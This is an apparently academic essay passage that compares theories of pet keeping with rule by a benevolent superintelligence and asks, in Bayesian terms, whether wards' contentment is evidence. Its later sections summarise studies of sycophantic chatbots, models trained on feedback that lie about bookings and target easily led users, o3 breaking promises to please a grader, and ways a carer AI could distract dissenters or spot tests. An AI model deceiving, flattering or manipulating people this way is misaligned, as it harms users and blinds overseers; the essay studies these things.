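Healey and Pepper also want to abolish pet keeping, but they object to the power that owners have. In liberal political thought, nobody has natural authority over anyone else, so anyone who rules another must be able to justify it. Healey and Pepper extend this to every animal that has preferences and acts on them. They set two conditions for a justification:

- The power must serve the interests of whoever is subject to it. An owner's wish for company does not count.
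- The ruler must not be to blame for the problem that the power solves.

They illustrate the condition about blame with Anna, who pushes a child into a pond because she enjoys giving orders and knows that only she can organise the rescue. The bystanders should obey her, since otherwise the child will drown, but they can still complain about how she came to be in charge. Similarly, an owner may have to keep a dog on a lead near traffic, but people put the dog there and go on breeding animals that need this protection.

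Parents also create dependants, but Healey and Pepper answer that parents are supposed to make their children independent, and that we would object to any who tried to keep them dependent.

The superintelligence satisfies the condition about interests better than most dog owners, because it rules for the wards' benefit. It has more trouble with the condition about blame, because although Ines and her neighbours do not know how to run a country, it ran the schools that never taught them how. It would have a better case with Marta's generation, provided it had not caused the troubles that led people to hand over power.

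Healey and Pepper also object to the risk that dependence creates. They borrow four warning signs from the political theorist Robert Goodin: the two parties have unequal power, the weaker one needs what the stronger provides, it cannot get this anywhere else, and the stronger is free to decide whether to provide it. Most pets are in this position, and so are the wards. As with the loan from Vasanti's brothers, the risk depends on how reliable the provider is.

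### Membership and a say

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject both ordinary pet keeping and its abolition. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) restate their view in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*. People took animals out of the wild, bred them to depend on human care and made them a caste of servants. When people have treated other people this way, justice has required them to accept the former slaves as full members of society rather than send them away. Kymlicka and Donaldson think domesticated animals are likewise owed citizenship.

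Citizenship would give animals a right to stay, health care, safe working conditions, retirement and a share in shaping the rules. They would also have duties, such as not biting people. Since animals cannot vote, people would have to learn what they want by offering them choices and watching what they do. Kymlicka and Donaldson expect that most horses would spend less time with people if they could, and that many dogs would want more human company.

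A review in Books & Ideas objects that animals cannot be citizens because they lack responsibility and liberty. Kymlicka and Donaldson point out that United Nations conventions already give young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities a right to participate, and that others must find ways to understand them. Their later book, *Animals and the Right to Politics*, argues that animals are entitled to collective self-determination. Donaldson discusses the book with Meijer in *Doing Politics with Animals*.

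A more practical danger is that keepers will interpret what their animals want in ways that suit themselves. Bill and Lou, two oxen, ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg, Bill refused to work with another ox. The college, which described the pair as members of its community, decided to kill both and serve them as hamburgers. A sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college said they would find the move too stressful.

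Kymlicka and Donaldson also criticise much of the research on farm animal welfare for taking the purpose of people's relationship with the animals for granted. Researchers assume that pigs exist to produce bacon and then ask whether pens or stalls cause them less stress. The survey of the wards likewise takes the superintelligence's rule for granted.

On this view, wards are owed a say suited to their abilities. For an ox, that may mean choosing its companions and work. Ines can read a budget, argue about it and vote, so a superintelligence that only watched her behaviour and adjusted her surroundings would be treating her like an ox. Kymlicka and Donaldson concede that animal citizenship would depend on human goodwill, since animals cannot effectively resist. They accept this kind of dependence for animals, but Sparrow finds it intolerable for people.

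### Whether a dog needs to be free

Cochrane (2009) gives the best-known argument for treating pets and people differently in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* To have an interest in something, in his sense, is for one's life to go better or worse because of it. The interest is intrinsic if the thing is good for one in itself, and instrumental if it is good only because it brings something else, such as pleasure. Cochrane argues that liberty is intrinsically good for most people but only instrumentally good for most animals. His argument runs as follows:

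1. Truman Burbank, the hero of *The Truman Show*, has a pleasant life, but without his knowledge it is a television programme and his wife is an actor. Most people think his life is not good for him, so liberty is not valuable merely for the pleasure it brings.
2. A slave whose upbringing has taught her to want only to serve her master gets what she wants. Most people think she would still be better off free, so liberty is not valuable merely for satisfying desires.
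3. What both lack is the chance to frame, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life.
4. Most animals have desires but cannot step back and assess them, so they cannot form such an idea.
5. Liberty is therefore not good in itself for most animals.

A dog with a loving owner can pursue his desires for food, company and exercise, whereas a slave with a kind master cannot choose and lead her own life. Cochrane makes the same contrast between breeding horses for show jumping and breeding children to be gymnasts. Painless training need not harm a horse, but imposing a whole way of life on a child harms the child.

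This does not excuse factory farms. A hen in a cramped cage has a strong interest in getting out because she is suffering. Polar bears and elephants need a lot of space to avoid frustration. Cochrane also thinks governments should ban keeping apes, whales and dolphins as a precaution, because these animals may be able to reflect on their desires. But he thinks people may keep other animals as long as they do not make them suffer.

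If Cochrane is right, people can keep a happy dog without wronging it, but a superintelligence cannot defend its rule over Ines by pointing to the dog. But his examples are less decisive about wardship. Truman's wife is deceiving him, and the slave believes that she is worth less than her master. These facts could explain why their lives seem bad, even to someone who does not care about liberty. A well-informed, self-respecting ward would have neither problem, and she would frame and pursue her own idea of a good life every day, though not in politics. Cochrane also allows people to choose to hand over authority, as Marta did.

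### Two replies to Cochrane

Valéry Giroux replies in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* that being able to act is enough to give an animal an interest in liberty, meaning freedom from interference or domination. Her French article *Le droit à la liberté des animaux sensibles* examines several simpler kinds of autonomy. For the philosopher Tom Regan, an animal is autonomous if it has preferences and acts to satisfy them. A hungry, restless dog that eats before running around outside shows that he prefers eating at that moment.

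Giroux also discusses Robert Garner's objection that Cochrane's argument applies to infants and people with severe mental disabilities. Cochrane accepts this, saying that nobody wrongs a baby by putting her in a nappy. But Garner points out that we interfere with babies for their own good, while we keep animals mostly for ours. This difference supports Healey and Pepper's condition about interests. It leaves open whether it would be wrong to rule someone who cannot reflect if the ruler wanted only to help. The superintelligence's position is closer to that case.

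In *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, Schmidt (2015) argues that keepers should give animals more freedom even if it is valuable to them only as a means. Keepers often cannot tell in advance which options an animal will need, because its wants change as it grows up and it cannot explain them. An animal may also become helpless if it has no control over its surroundings. In a 1967 experiment by Martin Seligman and Steve Maier, two groups of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one group could end them by pressing a panel. The dogs with control recovered quickly, while the others later showed signs of helplessness.

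Schmidt's example of a free pet is Tommy, a dog on his street in Santiago. A family fed Tommy, but he came and went as he liked, barked at cars, and visited the neighbours and other dogs. He had several homes to choose from, so he didn't depend on a single carer, which is one of Goodin's warning signs. The wards have private lives much like Tommy's, but they have only one carer.

A superintelligence has less reason than a dog owner to leave options open as a way of learning what its ward likes, because it might know better than Ines what she would enjoy, and it could ask her. She would still need control, though private choices might satisfy that need. Schmidt is concerned with the range of things an animal can do, and he doubts that animals have any reason to care about power that nobody uses. If he is right, Sparrow's complaint about domination makes more sense for people than for the pets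 he compares them to.

### Animals that work for free food

Regan gives the example of a captive wolf whose keeper feeds it well but leaves it no chance to hunt with other wolves. The wolf would lose nothing if it wanted only meat, but experiments on feeding suggest that many animals want more than the food itself.

In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen gave rats a choice between free food in a dish and food they had to earn by pressing a bar. Many pressed the bar anyway. Researchers have since found this behaviour, called contrafreeloading, in many other species. The animals may enjoy the activity, or they may be learning where to find food in case the free supply runs out. They usually do it less when they are very hungry or the work is hard.

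Breeding seems to affect how much animals will work for food they could have for free. In 2002 Swedish researchers found that red jungle fowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, did this more than white Leghorn laying hens. People bred Leghorns to lay eggs, and a bird that spends less energy searching for food has more left for laying. So the wish to do things for oneself can weaken over generations even if no breeder intends it.

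Cats are an exception. When Mikel Delgado and colleagues offered house cats a food puzzle beside an open tray in 2021, the cats ate more from the tray. Domestication alone doesn't explain this well, because people have changed cats less than they have changed dogs or hens. Cats hunt by waiting and pouncing, so a puzzle may not resemble the work they like. An animal can dislike one task and still want control over other parts of its life, such as which rooms it can enter.

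Healey and Pepper argue that exercising control over one's body and surroundings is itself part of an animal's well-being. The feeding experiments fit this view, but they also fit Cochrane's, since an animal that enjoys working for food gets pleasure from it. Applied to people, the experiments suggest that the wards would want things to do, which sailing and music provide. They give little evidence that the wards would want to make laws, because that is very different from pressing a bar for a pellet.

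The comparison of hens should worry a defender of wardship more. Ines's generation has inherited the same desires as its grandparents. But if the superintelligence selected embryos for placidity over many generations, the wards might come to resemble the Leghorns, and their contentment would be weaker evidence of what earlier people needed. This could happen even if the superintelligence selected only for good health or low anxiety.

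### Blind chickens and willing robots

In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed a strain of chickens that are born blind and seem to suffer less than sighted birds in crowded housing. If farmers are going to crowd their hens anyway, concern for the hens' welfare seems to favour using the blind ones. Most people find this repugnant, and Thompson asks what could be wrong with it.

Some of the repugnance comes from ignoring a better option. Suppose a sighted hen's life in a crowded shed is worth −3, a blind hen's life there is worth 1, and a sighted hen's life with room to roam is worth 6. The blind hen is better off than the sighted hen beside her, but a welfarist should tell the farmer to provide more room. The case is harder if the blind hen's life in the shed would also be worth 6. A welfarist then has no reason based on the hens' welfare to prefer the farm with more room. Theo, the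 designed ward, presents the same difficulty because he rates his life 9.

In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends designing robots to be content with serving people. He imagines a robot that is as intelligent as a person and designed to love doing laundry. He thinks letting it do our washing would be no worse than letting a retriever fetch a stick. He says it would not be a slave, because slaves work against their will. That definition is doubtful, because it implies that the woman in Cochrane's example, who wants only to serve her master, is not a slave either.

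Most critics reply that if it is permissible to design robots that love menial work, it must also be permissible to design human beings who love it. Petersen finds it surprisingly hard to say what would be wrong with that. A Kantian may object that we must not use people merely as means. Petersen answers that if a person designed to love doing laundry can choose her own ends, we respect her by letting her pursue them, and if she cannot, we wrong her no more than we wrong a washing machine. An Aristotelian may say that human beings have a natural way of flourishing, but robots have none apart from their design.

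Petersen takes most seriously the objection that the worker, like Mill's satisfied fool, has a poorer life than she might have had. He answers that it depends on whether she could have had another life. Making an existing philosopher love laundry would replace a better life with a worse one, but creating a new person who loves laundry adds a happy life and takes nothing from anyone. He argues that if adding a life without the higher pleasures made the world worse, the birth of a dolphin would too.

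Petersen admits that this leads to a well-known puzzle in population ethics. If adding happy but limited lives never makes things worse, it is hard to avoid what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

### Whom the design could wrong

By Petersen's standard, the superintelligence did two different things to Theo. It chose his embryo, and he would not exist without that choice. Later, when he already existed, it adjusted his brain. Petersen thinks it is plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires that he would have rejected beforehand. Losing interest in politics may not be servile, but the same reasoning applies if the younger Theo would have objected.

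The choice of embryo is harder to criticise on Theo's behalf, because he has a good life and a different choice would have produced someone else. Other people may have a complaint, including parents who wanted a child who would argue with them and first-generation wards who hoped their grandchildren would take power back. Petersen allows for complaints of this kind from parents. But these complaints would disappear if nobody had such hopes, and they do not show that the superintelligence wronged Theo.

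However, someone can owe his existence to an arrangement and still have a complaint about how others treat him within it. Many people born into slavery would never have existed if slave traders had not brought their parents together, but that did not justify keeping them enslaved. Similarly, even if making Theo placid wronged nobody, he now exists and could have a complaint about the superintelligence ruling him for the rest of his life.

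Petersen accepts a similar limit. He says that a laundry robot that thinks it over and decides to do something else must be free to leave, and that forcing it to go on would be slavery. He also doubts that anyone could own such a robot. His argument therefore permits designing contented servants only if they can leave. A ward whom the superintelligence designed to love wardship could not leave if she changed her mind. Petersen also warns that people who want cheap labour have a strong motive to find arguments like his convincing.

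### From pets to wards

The wards have much more freedom in their private lives than pets do. Nobody neuters them, chooses their friends or decides when to have them put down. They can also understand what they lack. Marta has had self-government and could resent losing it, which no dog can. Ines has never had it, but she could read about it and come to want it. Theo would find the argument boring, but he could follow it too.

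A later generation might be more like pets. Suppose the superintelligence selected embryos until people could no longer form or revise an idea of how they wanted to live, though they could still sail and make friends. The table compares these people with pets and with Ines.

| View | Well-kept pets | Ines | People who cannot form an idea of a good life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francione | People should stop breeding them | Should have grown up to be independent | Nobody should create more of them |
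| Healey and Pepper | The owner's power is illegitimate | Can complain that her ruler keeps her dependent | Can make the same complaint |
| Kymlicka and Donaldson | Are owed membership and choices | Is owed a share in making laws | Are owed a say that suits their abilities |
| Cochrane | Not wronged if they do not suffer | Has an interest in liberty for its own sake | Need liberty only as a means |
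| Giroux | Have an interest in liberty | Has an interest in liberty | Have an interest in liberty |
| Schmidt | Should have a wide range of options | Should have options, and may also care about her status | Should have a wide range of options |
| Petersen | Keeping them for work they enjoy is permissible | Not a designed servant, so his defence does not cover her | Creating them may be permissible if they are happy |

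Cochrane's view has an uncomfortable result in the last column. If the superintelligence's rule harms Ines because she can reflect on how to live, the superintelligence could avoid harming later generations by breeding people who cannot. Cochrane could call this breeding wrong, but he would need a reason other than an interest in liberty, because the people it produced would have no interest in liberty for its own sake. Healey and Pepper avoid the problem because they think any creature with a will of its own can object to being ruled. But their view implies that a happy spaniel can object too, which many people who would refuse to be wards will find hard to believe.

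## Whether satisfaction produced by the carer is evidence

A superintelligence that bred people who could not object to its rule would find high satisfaction when it surveyed them. Those people might have good lives. But a critic of the arrangement would have predicted the same survey results, so the results give her no reason to change her mind.

In the ward society, the average satisfaction score of 9 supports the superintelligence's rule only to the extent that contentment is more likely under an acceptable arrangement than under an unacceptable one. "Acceptable" can mean whatever the person judging thinks matters, such as the wards' capabilities, rights or pleasure. If someone is certain that rule by a superintelligence is always wrong, no evidence can change their mind, including the survey.

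### The argument in odds

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which evidence should change a person's confidence. It is easiest to use with odds. If a claim has a 75% chance of being true, the odds in its favour are 3 to 1. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

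Suppose someone thinks the ward society is as likely to be acceptable as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. Suppose first that the carer provides medicine and makes rules but has no special power over how people feel about them. She thinks the probability that the wards would be contented is 0.8 if the arrangement is acceptable and 0.3 if it is not. When she learns that they are contented, she should multiply her odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67, which raises her probability that the arrangement is acceptable from 50% to about 73%.

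Now suppose that the carer can make people contented either way, through their schooling, genes or a drug in the water. The probabilities might then be 0.99 and 0.97. The likelihood ratio is only 1.02, so her confidence rises from 50% to about 50.5%, although the wards give the same answers.

| | Contented if acceptable | Contented if unacceptable | Chance of acceptability if wards are contented | Chance of acceptability if wards are discontented |
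|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer with no special power over feelings | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% | 22% |
| Carer that can produce contentment either way | 0.99 | 0.97 | 50.5% | 25% |

Discontent is still informative in the second case. The wards would have a 1% chance of being discontented if the arrangement were acceptable and a 3% chance if it were not, so discontent lowers her odds that it is acceptable to 1 to 3, or 25%. For the same reason, the slave who complained to Colonel Lloyd gave much better evidence about him than all those who said they were contented, and a superintelligence would be believable if it judged against its own rule.

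The 25% figure depends on very small probabilities that nobody could measure well. If the carer produced contentment 99% of the time in both kinds of arrangement, discontent would be uninformative too. Even with the numbers in the table, a researcher should expect to find discontented wards only 2% of the time, so her survey will nearly always leave her beliefs almost unchanged.

More surveys would not help much. If ten annual surveys were independent, each with a ratio of 1.02, they would raise her confidence to 55%. But the same carer is behind all ten, and if it could produce the first result, she should have expected the other nine. She would learn more by investigating how the wards came to be contented. If she thinks the carer is as likely to have the special power as to lack it, a contented population should raise her confidence to about 58%. Good evidence that the carer lacks the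 power would bring this close to 73%.

None of this counts against wardship. Someone who was already 90% confident that it was acceptable, perhaps because of the superintelligence's record on disease, would still be 90% confident after the survey, but she would have to base that confidence on the record rather than the survey.

### The welfarist's answer

A doctor who cures a fever lowers the reading on the thermometer without tampering with it. A welfarist can say that a superintelligence that makes people satisfied isn't tampering with the evidence either. If satisfaction is what makes an arrangement good, a carer that produces it has succeeded. The second row of the table would then be impossible, because no arrangement that satisfied people could be unacceptable. Theo's satisfaction would count as much as Marta's, even though the superintelligence designed him to have it.

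This answer is sound if its premise is true. A critic who rejects it has to argue that satisfaction isn't welfare, or that welfare isn't all that matters. Pointing out who produced the satisfaction doesn't establish either claim.

However, a carer can also raise survey scores without making its wards better off, just as a doctor can lower a thermometer's reading by putting it in cold water. The survey measures what people say, while a welfarist cares about how they feel or how they judge their lives. One ward might say 9 because a lower number seems ungrateful, or because she learned at school that 9 is the normal answer. Another might sincerely judge her life to be a 9, having been taught to count her blessings, and still be bored most of the day. Both cases are a problem for a hedonist, but only the first is a problem for a theorist who identifies welfare with life satisfaction.

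Asking people how they feel at the moment doesn't solve the problem if the carer chooses when to ask. Suppose Ines's pleasure is 9 out of 10 during a weekly one-hour concert and 5 for the rest of her waking hours. A carer that always questioned her as the concert ended would record a 9, even though her average was barely above 5.

So the welfarist too needs the odds argument, to test whether high scores are more likely when the wards really are satisfied than when they are not. If the carer can raise the scores directly, they may again be hardly any more likely. This should trouble her more than it troubles Nussbaum, who can check whether people have food, schools and votes without asking how satisfied they are.

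### Chatbots that people rate highly

People already give high ratings to AI systems that may be serving them badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that flatter their users or agree with them too readily. They first collected 2,000 online forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. Eleven leading AI models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases on average.

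They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns, and half of them got a flattering version. Afterwards, these people rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, people trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

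If making up after a quarrel is usually good for people, approval in this experiment was misleading, because people were more likely to give high ratings to the chatbot that flattered them, which was usually worse for them.

The comparison was stark, though. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may simply have disliked being condemned. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement. They also didn't check who had been at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

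Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied chatbot use outside experiments. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

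In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found users who seemed to have been harmed. Some had adopted a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had confirmed, and most of them showed no regret. Their conversations were also rated above average. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that the chatbot wrote, and then expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Their conversations were rated well below average.

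So people's ratings seem to fall only when they notice that something has gone wrong. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify the second group. But the pattern fits the case of Ines, whose score could drop only after she learned the truth about her council.

These data are also limited because they come from one company's chatbot and from people who chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have a lasting wish to defer, as Marta does. High ratings also don't automatically produce a harmful chatbot. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it predicted people would like did not make disempowering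 answers much more or less common.

### Training systems to win approval

Researchers had expected this kind of trouble on theoretical grounds. In 2024, most methods of training AI treated people's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what happens when a system can change them. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training has rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start. She is in the same position as Jonas, who voted against the handover and then came to love being a ward.

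In another example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first time a system shows him one, his satisfaction is −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and his satisfaction is 100 each time he sees another. After three steps, his total is 100 points higher than if the system had left him alone. A system that maximizes his total satisfaction over time will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A superintelligence could plan over decades, leaving plenty of time for later satisfaction to make up for the first generation's distress.

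Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. A system that serves her final preferences is free to change them, while one that serves her initial preferences may stop her from ever changing her mind. They found that every standard either rewarded influence that people would not want or made the system so cautious that it would often do nothing.

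*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) soon gave the theory some experimental support. The researchers trained a small language model to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. It learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage drug use in those who wanted encouragement. The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to lead. The model learned to recognise these users from their details and gave the harmful advice almost entirely to them, while it treated the rest properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Because the users were themselves language models, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often real people would reward such behaviour.

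In the ward society, 2% would be 200,000 people. A researcher who interviewed 100 wards at random would have a 13% chance of meeting none of them.

More recent work has tried to say which kinds of influence are acceptable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that personalised assistants still aim at whatever their users seem to prefer now. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that a system's success in satisfying people's expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects their agency or has shaped what they want. They propose several limits on a system's influence, including that the person should endorse how things went when she looks back at the end. This limit alone would not protect the wards, because a carer that had shaped them for decades would also have shaped how they judged the past.

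It is also hard to tell a system that wants approval from one that wants to help, because the two behave identically as long as helping wins approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

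The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's behavior therefore depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. Someone who saw only the late copy that kept its promise 91% of the time could easily have concluded that it was honest.

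### From chatbots to a benevolent superintelligence

None of these systems was benevolent in the sense the example requires. Training rewarded them for good scores, whereas the carer really wants its wards to live well. If we assume the carer is benevolent, the studies give no reason to think the wards are badly off.

Real wards could not assume that their carer was benevolent. They would have to judge, and their own satisfaction would be the most obvious evidence. But a carer that aimed only for high scores would satisfy them too, and would probably be much better at it than today's chatbots. The studies make it more plausible that training could produce such a carer, and that the people in its care would not notice.

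A well-meaning carer could also go wrong. Suppose it wants the wards to flourish and uses the annual survey to measure its progress. Over the years it keeps whatever raises the average score, including school lessons that make people ashamed to complain, and it might believe that it is helping.

The comparison has limits. A user who gives a thumbs-up is reacting to a single conversation, while a ward who rates her life has lived with the results of the superintelligence's decisions for years. The people who regretted their messages found out quickly that the advice had been bad, and wards would have much longer to find out. It should be harder to fool people about their whole lives than about a quarrel, unless the carer controls what they can discover. The models Cheng and colleagues tested are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter people less or do it more skilfully.

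### What could make contentment informative again

The wards' answers would be better evidence if the carer did not try to influence them. An independent office could run the survey, keep individual answers secret, and ensure that the superintelligence's training and powers did not depend on the average answer. The probabilities might then be closer to 0.8 and 0.3 than to 0.99 and 0.97.

But the superintelligence could predict most of the answers from the wards' faces and conversations, without seeing the survey. Engineers could test whether survey scores influence its care by using the method that Højmark and colleagues used. They would train one copy of the carer to believe that high scores would keep it in power and another to believe that scores made no difference, then compare how the copies treated people. A superintelligence might recognise the test, as some current models do when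 a prompt states what the grader prefers. That is one reason the researchers used training instead of prompts.

A carer could also harm people by ignoring their future reports. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life. A system that served only his present ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. His low satisfaction scores would at least be genuine evidence that something was wrong.

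Contentment is also stronger evidence when people can leave. If the superintelligence offered the self-governing island and most of those who tried it came back, this might be twice as likely under an acceptable arrangement as under an unacceptable one. Even odds that the arrangement is acceptable would then become 2 to 1, or 67%. This evidence could mislead if people came back only for their families, or if the superintelligence had supplied the island badly or used its schools to teach everyone to fear the place. The people who went might also be unusual. And a ward who can leave for good is largely free of her carer's power, so her contentment may be a poor guide to how people feel when they cannot leave.

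Open dissent would help because a lack of complaints is evidence of satisfaction only where people can safely complain. The wards can already say what they like, but they would also need newspapers and meetings that the superintelligence did not run, and a way to make their complaints known to everyone. If few people complained under those conditions, that would be some evidence that few had complaints. The superintelligence could undermine this evidence without censoring anyone. Like the model that picked out 2% of its users, it could identify the few wards likely to start a movement and distract each of them with an absorbing hobby. It might also tolerate loud dissent because dissent changed nothing, in which case sensible people might not bother to complain.

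A comparison group would show how contented people are without the carer. Suppose 100,000 people had the same medicine and wealth as the wards but governed themselves and had no contact with the superintelligence. If they also averaged 9, the wards' score would be no argument for wardship. If they averaged 7, the superintelligence would probably be making its wards more satisfied, though the two groups might also use the scale differently. But a drug in the water could produce the same gap. The outsiders would be more useful as inspectors, who could spend a year among the wards and report on how they lived, though each visit would give the superintelligence a chance to influence them.

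Finally, people could fix their standards before the handover, while they still had the power to refuse it. They might agree that the arrangement had failed if life expectancy fell, if most adults could not explain how the superintelligence made its rules, or if fewer than half the towns could still draw up a budget by themselves. The superintelligence could not pass such a test by persuading people to expect less, although it could pass by teaching everyone to recite an explanation they did not understand. Later generations might also be stuck with bad standards, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues found with serving a person's initial preferences. Letting the wards revise the standards would avoid this, but it would give the superintelligence a reason to influence the revisions.

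Several of these safeguards together could provide strong evidence. If the results from the island, the newspapers and the inspectors were independent, and each was twice as likely under an acceptable arrangement as under an unacceptable one, even odds that the arrangement is acceptable would rise to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. The results would not be independent if the superintelligence had supplied the island, chosen the editors and briefed the inspectors. One deception could then explain all three, so the odds should move much less.
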